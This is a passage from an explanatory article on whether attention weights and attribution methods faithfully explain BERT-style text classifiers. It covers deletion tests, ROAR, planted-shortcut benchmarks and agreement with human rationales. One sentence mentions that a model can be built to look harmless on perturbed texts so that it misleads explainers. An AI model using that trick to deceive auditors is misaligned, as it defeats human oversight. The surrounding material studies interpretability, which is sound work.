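Here vᵢ is the gap that would result if word i had all the weight. Suppose that in the Academia.edu clause "terminate" has a weight of 0.6 and a v of 1, "notice" has a weight of 0.2 and a v of 15, and the other words share the remaining 0.2 and each have a v of 4. The products are 0.6, 3.0 and 0.8, which add up to 4.4 and give the same 98.8 percent as before. "Terminate" has three times the weight of "notice" but contributes only a fifth as much. If a word's v is negative, a high weight on the word makes the label less likely, and the weights alone don't show the sign of v.

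vᵢ also depends on words other than word i, because information passes between words inside the encoder. By the time the attention layer weights the vector for "terminate", that vector may mostly reflect the missing notice. If the encoder spread the evidence evenly, every v would be 4.4, and since the weights add up to 1, the gap would be 4.4 whatever the weights were.

BERT adds further complications, because it applies attention in every layer and does so several times in parallel. Each parallel copy, called a head, has its own queries, keys and values:

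A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output = AV

Each row of the table A holds one token's weights on all the tokens, and d is the length of a key vector. With 12 layers of 12 heads, BERT computes 144 such tables, or 230,400 weights for a text of 40 tokens. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) cites evidence that some heads mainly follow a grammatical relation or a fixed distance between tokens. An average over heads counts these heads the same as heads that matter more to the label.

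Each layer also adds a token's old vector to the result, so information can bypass attention altogether. Attention rollout accounts for this by replacing each layer's attention table A with (A + I)/2 before multiplying the tables together, where I is the table in which every token puts all its weight on itself. This assumes that attention and the old vector contribute equally, but the real proportions depend on the sizes of the vectors. *Order in the Court* (2021) notes that some researchers have therefore proposed taking those sizes into account.

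### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should lead to a different prediction. Their main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions, carrying information along. They trained it on seven two-label classification datasets, on question answering, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

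The first test ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out, then correlated the rankings. It repeated the comparison between attention and gradients for a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately. The ranges below cover the two labels of each dataset.

| Dataset | LSTM, attention and gradients | LSTM, attention and leave-one-out | Separate words, attention and gradients |
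|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews, sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge notes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

Attribution methods often disagree with each other, so the modest correlations for the LSTM are weak evidence by themselves. Jain and Wallace say that neither gradients nor leave-one-out should count as the ground truth. The difference between the encoders is stronger evidence. Attention agrees with gradients much better when the encoder cannot mix information between words, which suggests that mixing is a large part of the problem.

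For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained classifier and the word vectors but changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high weight. Moving the attention to "was" left the classifier's output at 0.01, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed it by only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the difference they found was close to the theoretical maximum. But when the classifier had detected diabetes, changing the weights did change its output, probably because a few words in the notes are strong signs of the diagnosis.

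Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They ignored the original words and tested only whether the attention weights showed which vectors mattered to the output layer. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. The models classified Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics, and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews by rating.

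Some of these classifiers apply their final attention layer to whole sentences, and a text usually has no more than about ten. Removing the sentence with the highest weight generally affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 percent of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted label.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the label changed. They compared this order with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every classifier with an encoder that mixed words, the gradient order changed the label sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's results.

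Serrano and Smith acknowledge that several sentences may each reveal the topic, like the cues in the either-cue classifier, so the classifier may have used the sentence with the highest attention weight even if removing it doesn't change the label. But redundancy cannot explain why removing items in order of their gradients so often changed the label with fewer removals than going by attention weights.

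Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. The attention layer is trained together with the rest of the network, so detaching the weights and setting them by hand for each text produces weights that the trained classifier would never have computed. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't refute the first. An average IMDB review in these experiments has 179 words, and the weights only have to add up to 1 and produce roughly the same gap between the two labels, so it would be surprising if no alternatives existed.

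They proposed their own tests, the first of which checked whether the classifier needs attention at all. They retrained the LSTM with the same fixed weight on every word and compared its F1 score with the original model's. F1 combines the share of positive examples a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
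| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia (hospital discharge notes) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the last two datasets as test cases, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This excludes Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations, which came from 20 Newsgroups. Equal weights reduce performance most on Diabetes, where Jain and Wallace also found that changing the weights could change the output. Attention may well be more informative where the classifier depends on it, but a handful of datasets is too few to establish that.

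Retraining with eight random seeds showed how much the attention weights vary with the seed alone. They were fairly stable on SST but differed considerably from run to run for patients without diabetes, which makes it less meaningful that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights for those patients.

Another test used the LSTM's attention weights in a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. On Diabetes, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the LSTM's. The LSTM's weights also scored highest on the test's other datasets. They clearly pick out words that are informative about the label, but this doesn't show that the LSTM's decision depended on those words, because its encoder had already spread information from them to other positions in the text.

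Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed that a model can learn quite different attention weights and still make the same decisions, so innocuous-looking weights do not prove that a decision relied on innocuous words. On most datasets, the simple network did poorly with these substitute weights, scoring 0.592 on SST against 0.824 with the originals, so ordinary training does not produce arbitrary weights.

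The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they advise caution to anyone who expects attention to give the one true explanation of a decision. Jain and Wallace's warning still largely holds for faithfulness. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) adds that both positions rest mainly on experiments, which did not cover BERT.

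### Transformer classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still dispute whether attention weights explain a decision, according to Han and colleagues, but practice has moved towards treating attention as one part of an explanation, as Contrast-CAT does. Eggen and colleagues multiply each attention weight by its gradient, discard the negative gradients and divide the result among the tokens with Shapley values. They note that raw attention weights provably cannot be Shapley values. The gradient supplies some of the information the weight lacks by estimating how much the output depends on that weight.

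Researchers still use raw attention weights as explanations. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) train BERT-based hate-speech classifiers to match words that people highlighted, and they treat attention as a "practical and widely adopted proxy" for a model's own explanation.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) compared attention in BERT classifiers with other attribution methods on sentiment (SST-2), grammatical errors (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). The F1 scores measure how well each method agrees with words that people marked, so they reflect plausibility rather than faithfulness.

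| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last-layer attention, averaged over heads | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Learned combination of heads | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

Simple attention beats integrated gradients on all three datasets, but on CoLA every method except the learned combination does worse than picking words at random. The learned combination is a small network that takes each head's attention weights to and from the classification token for a given token and predicts whether a person would mark that token. Mihaila trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third. Its success shows that the heads contain information about which words people consider important. But it learns to imitate people, like the text generator in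 Jacovi and Goldberg's example, so its highlights may be plausible without being faithful.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, combined heads in a similar way but aimed at faithfulness. They studied language models that generate text. Averaged attention gives good attributions for some of these models and very poor ones for others. Their method fits a coefficient for each head to predict how the probability of the model's answer changes when random parts of the input are removed. Fitting took the equivalent of about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new text took less time than a single run, and the scores were about as good as those from fitting a separate linear model to many deletions for each text.

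Attention can therefore support a faithful attribution, at least in these models. But the evidence for this comes from the deletions, and a classifier would need the same kind of calibration before anyone could trust its attention weights.

### Attention over stored sentences

Some classifiers apply the weighted sum to stored sentences, such as reasons written by experts. Each vector hᵢ then represents a sentence instead of a word, and its weight depends on how well the sentence matches the input. The sentence with the highest weight looks even more like an explanation than a highlighted word does, because it states a full reason.

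Ruggeri, Lippi and Torroni (2021) built a classifier of this kind for unfair contract terms. In *Combining Transformers with Natural Language Explanations*, they point out that a weight based on similarity does not measure what a stored sentence contributes to the task. Their output layer receives the clause's own vector as well as the weighted sum of the stored sentences, so it could label the Academia.edu clause unfair because of "sole discretion" even if a stored sentence about missing grounds had a weight close to 1.

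An older model in their comparison shows how little a classifier may need its stored sentences. It gave none of them a weight above 0.5 for any unfair termination clause, yet its F1 score on that category was 0.602, slightly above the 0.583 of a network with no stored sentences at all. (Smaller weights could still have had some influence, since the weights in these models don't have to add up to 1.)

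A high weight on a stored sentence shows that the model matched the sentence with the clause, but not that the sentence changed the decision. To test whether it did, an engineer has to apply occlusion to the stored sentences, deleting as a group any that make the same point.

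## How faithfulness is tested and where the tests fail

Occlusion can test a whole explanation as well as a single word or a stored sentence. The tester deletes everything the explanation marks as important, runs the classifier again and measures how much the output changes. Most tests of faithfulness work this way. They can expose a bad explanation, but their results also depend on how the classifier handles text with parts missing, and it is hard to separate this effect from the quality of the explanation.

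### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures that are now in common use. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets, ranging from film reviews to reports of clinical trials, in which people have highlighted the evidence for each label. Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label for the text x, and let r be the words that an explanation highlights. Then

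comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a contract clause a 0.95 probability of being unfair, and an explanation highlights "at any time" and "without notice". Without those words the probability is 0.40, and with only those words it is 0.90. Comprehensiveness is then 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the highlighted words removes the classifier's evidence. It should also have low sufficiency, because the highlighted words can support the decision without the rest. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a lower score means the words come closer to being sufficient. Either score can be negative if the probability rises when words are removed.

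An explanation that highlights the whole text gets a perfect sufficiency of 0 and also does very well on comprehensiveness, so only explanations of the same length can be compared fairly. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the tokens in turn and average the results. They also report results for random scores as a baseline.

The two-cue classifiers show how redundant evidence causes trouble here, as it does for occlusion. The clause contains both "terminate" and "without notice". Each cell gives comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second.

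| Highlighted words | Either cue is enough | Both cues needed |
|---|---|---|
| "terminate" only | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Both cues | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| A word the classifier ignores | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

In the either-cue classifier, "terminate" gets a comprehensiveness of 0 because "without notice" still produces the label after "terminate" is deleted. A word that the classifier ignores also gets 0, and only sufficiency distinguishes the two words. In the both-cues classifier, highlighting "terminate" alone gets the maximum comprehensiveness score, although the highlight leaves out half of the evidence. Its sufficiency is poor, however, because "terminate" alone doesn't produce the label. A tester who reports only one of the measures can therefore reach the wrong conclusion even in these tiny classifiers, where deletion has no side effects.

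### Text unlike the training data

When applied to a real classifier, these tests have the same problem with unnatural text as occlusion. Sufficiency tests are especially prone to it because they may keep only five words of a long document.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, show that classifiers can handle masked text badly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, in the ordinary way and then masked every token in the test texts. Only the length of each text remained, so the classifiers should have done at least as well as always predicting the most common label. They did worse, probably because fine-tuning on intact texts had erased what the model had learned about mask tokens. A developer can also exploit this weakness by building a model that appears harmless on perturbed texts, which misleads explainers that depend on them.

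Removing tokens can lower a classifier's performance simply because it was not trained on texts with gaps. One remedy is to retrain, as in ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the supposedly important tokens from the training and test texts, trains a new classifier on what remains, and compares its performance with that of a classifier trained after random removal. If the explanation found the important words, the new classifier should do worse.

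But retraining takes a lot of compute, and it tests a different classifier from the one whose decisions need explaining. The gaps left by the removed words can also reveal the label, because explanations for different labels may produce recognisable patterns. Redundant cues remain a problem too. If the tester removes "without notice" from every contract, a new classifier can learn to rely on "terminate" and do just as well, even if the original never used that word. A later version of the procedure recomputes the scores after each round of removal, so the second cue can rank highest once the first is gone.

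Madsen and colleagues propose fine-tuning the classifier on masked texts so that it learns to handle gaps. Half of the texts in each training batch stay intact. For each of the others, the software picks a masking rate between 0 and 100 percent and hides that share of the tokens at random. On 16 datasets this did not reduce performance on intact texts, although training took more passes through the data, and some runs on two synthetic datasets were unstable. The researchers also compared the network's internal vectors for masked test texts with those for randomly masked validation texts. Only the classifiers fine-tuned on masked texts consistently passed this check. Passing means only that a statistical test found no difference, so it doesn't prove that the masked texts are familiar to the classifier.

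With such a classifier, the tester masks the highest-scoring tokens, recomputes the scores, masks the next batch, and repeats this until every token is masked. The result is the average gap, in percentage points, between performance under random masking and under this targeted masking. A negative value means random masking lowered performance more. SST-2 contains short film reviews, and bAbI-2 is a synthetic question-answering dataset.

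| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Size of the gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Occlusion | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

All of these methods except the size of the gradient distinguish words that support the label from words that count against it, which helps them on this test. Beam search does well, unsurprisingly, because it looks directly for the masking order that hurts the classifier most. Its result is still useful to someone who wants to know which words are most damaging to remove. Gradient times input is worse than random on the film reviews, so its highlights there would mislead anyone who used them to find those words.

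The drawback is that an engineer with an ordinary BERT classifier must retrain it. Unlike with ROAR, though, the engineer can deploy the retrained classifier, so the model tested is the same one that makes the decisions.

In their work on Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness by two conditions. The first, agreement, means that if an explanation gives "notice" a score of 1.5, masking the word should lower the logit by 1.5, within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, means that training must have covered the kind of change the test makes. An ordinary deletion test checks something like agreement but relies on validity without checking it.

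### Tests with a known answer

Testers would not have to rely on deleting words if they knew which ones a classifier used. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) make this possible by planting such words themselves. They begin by examining how a BERT classifier responds to the word "eastwood" in a film review. Gradient size gives the word the highest score in the review, LIME and gradient times input give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to associate certain names with a label cannot tell from these conflicting scores whether it has.

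Their procedure starts with a real dataset and adds copies of some of its texts, making the dataset 20 percent larger. Each copy contains invented tokens that determine its label by a fixed rule:

- **Single token:** one invented token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** those tokens determine the label only if a further invented token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the label depends on which comes first.

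For rules involving more than one token, some ordinary texts also receive a single invented token and keep their original label, so the classifier has to learn the combination.

The tester then checks that the classifier uses the rule. Bastings and colleagues tried all three rules on two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments, some of them toxic. On test texts where the rule determined the label, their BERT classifiers were right at least 99.7 percent of the time. Classifiers trained on the original data were right 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing. Nothing else in those texts predicts the label, so the BERT classifiers must be relying on the invented tokens.

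Two measures then compare a method's scores with this known answer. Precision is the share of planted tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is the number planted. Mean rank is the position of the lowest-ranked planted token, averaged over texts. If a method ranks one token of an ordered pair first and the other seventh, its precision for that text is 0.5 and its rank is 7.

Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even with simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as simplistic worked very well for BERT. Results also depended on small choices, such as the baseline for integrated gradients or whether a method explained logits or probabilities. These choices are rarely shown with the coloured words users see.

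The planted rules resemble real faults. For example, BERT classifiers trained on IMDB reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". But a planted token is an unusually strong, concentrated signal, and a method that finds it may still fail when a decision rests on many weak hints spread over a page. Madsen and colleagues add that results from doctored data may not carry over to the classifier and dataset of interest. The procedure is probably most useful for comparing methods for a specific dataset and type of classifier. An engineer can plant a shortcut in a contract dataset, train the intended type of classifier on it, and see which method finds the shortcut.

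Randomisation checks test whether explanations depend on what a classifier learned. The tester replaces the classifier's trained parameters with random numbers, or trains it on shuffled labels, and computes the explanations again. If a method still highlights the same words, its explanations cannot reflect what the classifier learned from the correct labels. The method may just highlight rare words or words at the start of a text. Passing the check does not establish faithfulness, since an explanation can depend on the training and still highlight the wrong words.

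The same control is useful for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal vectors. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde trained probes to recover the diagnosis from the vectors of their dementia classifier. The probes' F1 score was 0.80 with the real diagnoses and 0.47 with shuffled ones, so they had not succeeded merely by memorising arbitrary labels. Even a successful probe shows only that the vectors contain the information, which the classifier may not use.

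### What the scores cannot settle

Better testing cannot remove every doubt, because some questions cannot be answered from the scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if each feature gets the score it would get on its own whenever the model merely adds up separate functions of its features.

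Their theorem concerns a user who sees the scores for one input and wants to know whether raising a feature somewhat would increase or reduce the model's output, or whether the output depends on that feature at all. If the model comes from a sufficiently rich class, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to answer these questions better than random guessing.

An attribution that satisfies completeness may not show how a small change in a feature would affect the score. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and gives a score of 1 to an applicant with an income of 1 and a score of 0 to the baseline income of 0. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between these scores, so the attribution for income is 1 − 0 = 1. This is true if the score rises steadily with income, so that a little more income would help the applicant. It is also true if the score climbs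 to 2 at an income of 0.5 and is falling when it reaches 1 at an income of 1, so that a little more income would hurt the applicant. If the model gave equal scores at incomes of 0 and 1, the attribution would be 0, however steeply the score changed around an income of 1.

With many features, a rich class of models contains endless pairs that have identical attributions but behave quite differently near the input, as well as pairs that behave identically there but have different attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, a conclusion that does not follow from the values alone.

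The theorem assumes that the features vary continuously around the input, or at least take more than a few values, and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of models can represent enough piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can do. The result is a worst-case guarantee, so it does not show that SHAP misleads users about most classifiers. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments with eight datasets, but those datasets contained tables and images, not text.

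The theorem does not directly cover deleting words, because a word is usually either present or absent, although it can apply to changes in a word's vector. But the two-cue classifiers pose much the same problem, since a Shapley value of 0.5 fits both.

Most attribution methods correctly describe linear models, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of a very small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times on inputs that answer it. A company that wants to know whether its clause would pass without "at its sole discretion" can run the classifier once on a properly rewritten clause, without using attribution.

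The result from Bilodeau and colleagues requires complicated models, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It also proves that scores for groups can succeed, which fits the two-cue classifiers, where a score for the pair supplies the missing information.

### What a sufficiency score reflects

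*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) found no reliable support for the common view that a low sufficiency score means the highlighted words carry strong evidence. If that view were right, a network should learn to find those words easily, and training a classifier to attend to them should improve it. Kamp and colleagues tested for both effects using words that people had highlighted in six datasets, including film reviews, hate speech and arguments. They fine-tuned the small transformers BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo three times each per task and found no reliable sign of either effect.

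The same highlights also scored differently with different models. BERT's average score across the tasks was positive, meaning that its confidence fell without the surrounding text, while ModernBERT's was negative overall. Removing the unhighlighted words gave similar scores to masking them, so the choice of procedure does not explain the difference between the models.

More surprisingly, the classifiers were often right about the texts whose highlights looked least sufficient. Kamp and colleagues compared the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency scores, where a high score means less sufficient highlights, with the tenth that had the lowest. On the task where training with highlights had helped each model most, accuracy after that training was higher in the top tenth by 62 percentage points for BERT and 75 for GPT-Neo, but only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. Part of this gap is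 probably arithmetic, because the probability of the correct label can fall a long way only if it starts high, and then the prediction is usually correct.

Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures how much the context affects the prediction, and they suggest calling it "contextual impact". On this reading, a sufficiency of 0.05 does not show that a highlight is strong. Researchers can still use the measure to rank several explanations of the same classifier's decisions, as long as the explanations highlight the same number of words.

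In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) asked whether making a classifier fairer also changes how faithful its explanations are. Their classifier, based on a BERT model pre-trained on legal texts, predicts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case allegedly violates. They added a training penalty that pushes apart the vectors of opposites such as "honest" and "deceptive" or "capable" and "incapable", because stereotypes tend to follow these dimensions of warmth and competence. They trained each version with five random seeds and explained 200 test cases. The table gives average sufficiency when the test keeps only the highest-scoring tokens and masks the rest.

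| Tokens kept | SHAP, ordinary | SHAP, with penalty | Integrated gradients, ordinary | Integrated gradients, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.168 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 | 0.126 | 0.195 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 | 0.124 | 0.257 |

SHAP's sufficiency got worse in all five seeds at every threshold, while comprehensiveness, fairness and accuracy barely changed. For example, the average gap between ethnic groups in the rate of positive predictions went from 0.119 to 0.117. A control with randomly paired words instead of opposites produced the same pattern, so the effect comes from this type of penalty, not from warmth or competence. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that an auditor who watched only the explanations would have noticed a change but learned nothing about fairness.

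That conclusion is well supported, but it is less clear that the explanations became less faithful. Inputs were limited to 512 tokens, so keeping 1 percent leaves about five words among some 500 masks. Keeping ten times as many words barely changed SHAP's sufficiency score in the ordinary classifier and worsened it in the one with the penalty. This would be odd if the score mainly measured how well SHAP chose the words. The penalty may instead have changed how the classifier responds to heavily masked inputs. El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge the problem with masking, and a comparison with randomly chosen words would help show whether the score reflects SHAP's choices or the masking. The effect also varied by model, appearing in two of three runs with RoBERTa, while general-purpose BERT showed almost no average change.

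### Accurate classifiers with unfaithful word scores

The dementia classifiers of Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suggest that a better classifier does not necessarily have better explanations. One of them adds a sentence with a blank for the diagnosis to each transcript and predicts the missing word. Another adds the same sentence but classifies from the usual classification token, and a third uses only the transcript. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde trained each design with five seeds and tested it on 48 transcripts.

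The words were ranked by how strongly integrated gradients linked them to dementia. Deleting the top words should lower the predicted probability of dementia, and restoring them should raise it. The table gives the size of each effect for the top 20 percent of words. Positive numbers are effects in the expected direction.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in the blank | 0.829 | 0.006 | −0.035 |
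| Classification token, with added sentence | 0.808 | 0.043 | 0.079 |
| Classification token, transcript only | 0.808 | 0.014 | 0.081 |

The most accurate classifier had the least faithful word scores. Its lead in accuracy was about one transcript in 48, so the finding is better read as a warning that accuracy does not guarantee faithful explanations. The added sentence does not explain the difference, since the second classifier had it too. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suspect that the prediction at the blank depends on interactions between the transcript and the surrounding sentence that word scores cannot separate.

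A deletion test on a single network would also miss the variation between training runs seen with the word "cookies". "Curtains" counted against dementia fairly consistently, with an average score of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, while "reach" had the highest average in favour of dementia, 0.25, but a standard deviation of 0.19. Most of the 20 words with the most extreme averages had a standard deviation smaller than the average. This is somewhat reassuring, though words on which the runs agree are more likely to have extreme averages in the first place.

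### Intervening inside the model

Besides masking words, a tester can change the model's internal vectors while it runs. Single numbers in those vectors rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few features in a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as praise.

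In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used a dictionary of 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score how much each feature contributed to a probe's output. To test the effect of a feature on GPT-2 itself, they set it to zero (ablation) or increased it (steering). After each change, they rebuilt the layer's vector, ran the rest of the model, and measured the gap between its logits for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

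For a small neural probe, the three methods agreed with each other fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80 over 116 features. They agreed much less with the effects of steering. SHAP's correlation was 0.28 with the size of the effect and −0.16 with its direction, the latter not statistically distinguishable from zero. The common practice of trusting a word or feature because several methods highlight it is therefore risky, since methods that use similar gradients and baselines can share the same mistake.

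The scores explain the probe, but the interventions measure GPT-2's choice of the next word, so the low correlations combine any errors in SHAP with differences between the two models. SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still fail this test if the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this set-up deliberately, because people usually want such scores to explain the language model.

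Another of their tests used 100 pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. When the edit added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature whose activity had changed above an unchanged one 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the edit deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, SHAP did so 52 percent of the time. GPT-2's output had moved in the expected direction in 77 percent of those pairs, so the deletion usually had an effect that SHAP couldn't trace. This is a serious limitation for contracts, where a clause may be unfair because it gives no grounds for termination.

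### Conclusions that survive a change of metric

ERASER's results show how much can depend on the choice of measure. The table lists comprehensiveness, then sufficiency, for BERT-based classifiers. The task in FEVER is to judge whether a source supports a claim, in MultiRC it is reading comprehension, and in e-SNLI it is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random scores |
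|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 and 0.097 | 0.142 and 0.112 | 0.187 and 0.093 | 0.058 and 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 and 0.122 | 0.059 and 0.136 | 0.212 and 0.014 | 0.034 and 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 and 0.052 | 0.077 and 0.064 | 0.213 and −0.079 | 0.029 and 0.081 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 and 0.583 | 0.180 and 0.472 | 0.437 and 0.389 | 0.081 and 0.487 |

LIME beats attention on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all seven ERASER datasets, so that conclusion is fairly safe for these models. The comparison between attention and gradients is less certain because it depends on the measure. Gradients win on comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, but attention wins on sufficiency on five of them. On FEVER, attention is barely distinguishable from random scores by either measure.

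LIME fits its explanations to a classifier's outputs on texts with words deleted, so a deletion test may favour it. Occlusion, which also removes words, does well even on classifiers fine-tuned on masked text. This suggests that such methods do not outperform others only because ordinary classifiers react strangely to missing words, but it doesn't show that they would outperform them on a test without deletions.

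Rankings can also change when the tester retrains the model instead of training it to accept masks. Madsen and colleagues compare their results from masked fine-tuning with earlier ones from recursive ROAR, which retrains the model. On SST-2, when all three methods ignore the sign of a word's contribution, both tests rank integrated gradients first, the size of the gradient second and gradient times input third. On bAbI-2, integrated gradients ranks first with masked fine-tuning and last with ROAR. The models also differ, so the choice of test may not be the only cause.

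The most widely supported conclusion is that no attribution method is the most faithful for every model and task. Deletion, retraining and planted-shortcut tests all support it. An engineer therefore can't use a published ranking to choose a method for a new contract classifier. It is safer to run a deletion test on that classifier, with random scores for comparison, and to plant a shortcut in a copy of the training data to see which methods find it.

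## Why a classifier's evidence differs from an expert's reasons

If an attribution method passes a deletion test and finds a planted shortcut, an engineer has good grounds to think its highlights show what the classifier used. A lawyer may still not recognise the highlighted words as reasons. This mismatch has several causes, and only some are faults in the classifier.

### How closely models and people agree

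To measure the mismatch, researchers ask people to mark the words that support a label, then compare these with the words that a model or an attribution method selects. Simply counting the words on which the two agree is misleading, because both leave most words unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of words on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each marks 20 words of a 100-word clause at random, they will agree on about 68 words. If 12 of their marked words are the same, they agree on 84 words, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

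In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024, revised 2026) compared human annotators with four fairly small language models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral). For film reviews and news articles about forced labour, they asked each model to classify a text and then, if the label was correct, to list the words that supported it. For climate claims, the models selected evidence from five Wikipedia statements per claim and then judged the claim. The selected words are therefore each model's own account of its evidence rather than an attribution.

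| Task | Average length in tokens | Kappa between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews in English | 21 | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Forced labour: abusive working and living conditions | 945 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Climate claims | 200 | 0.12–0.24 |

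Agreement is highest where a few obvious words indicate the label. Film reviewers write to express an opinion, and articles about overtime or violence contain words like "hours" and "sexual", but no such words mark abuse of vulnerability. The climate claims are often vague. One is that the polar bear population has been growing, with no place or period given, and one of the statements retrieved to check it mentions bears but not polar bears. The best model's 0.24 is less poor than it looks, because the three people who annotated these claims reached an average kappa of only 0.36 with each other.

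Most of the annotators were not experts in the subject. Crowd workers and people with linguistic training marked the film reviews, and two students and one of the researchers marked the climate claims. Brandl and Eberle note that legal scholars might have marked different passages in the forced-labour articles.

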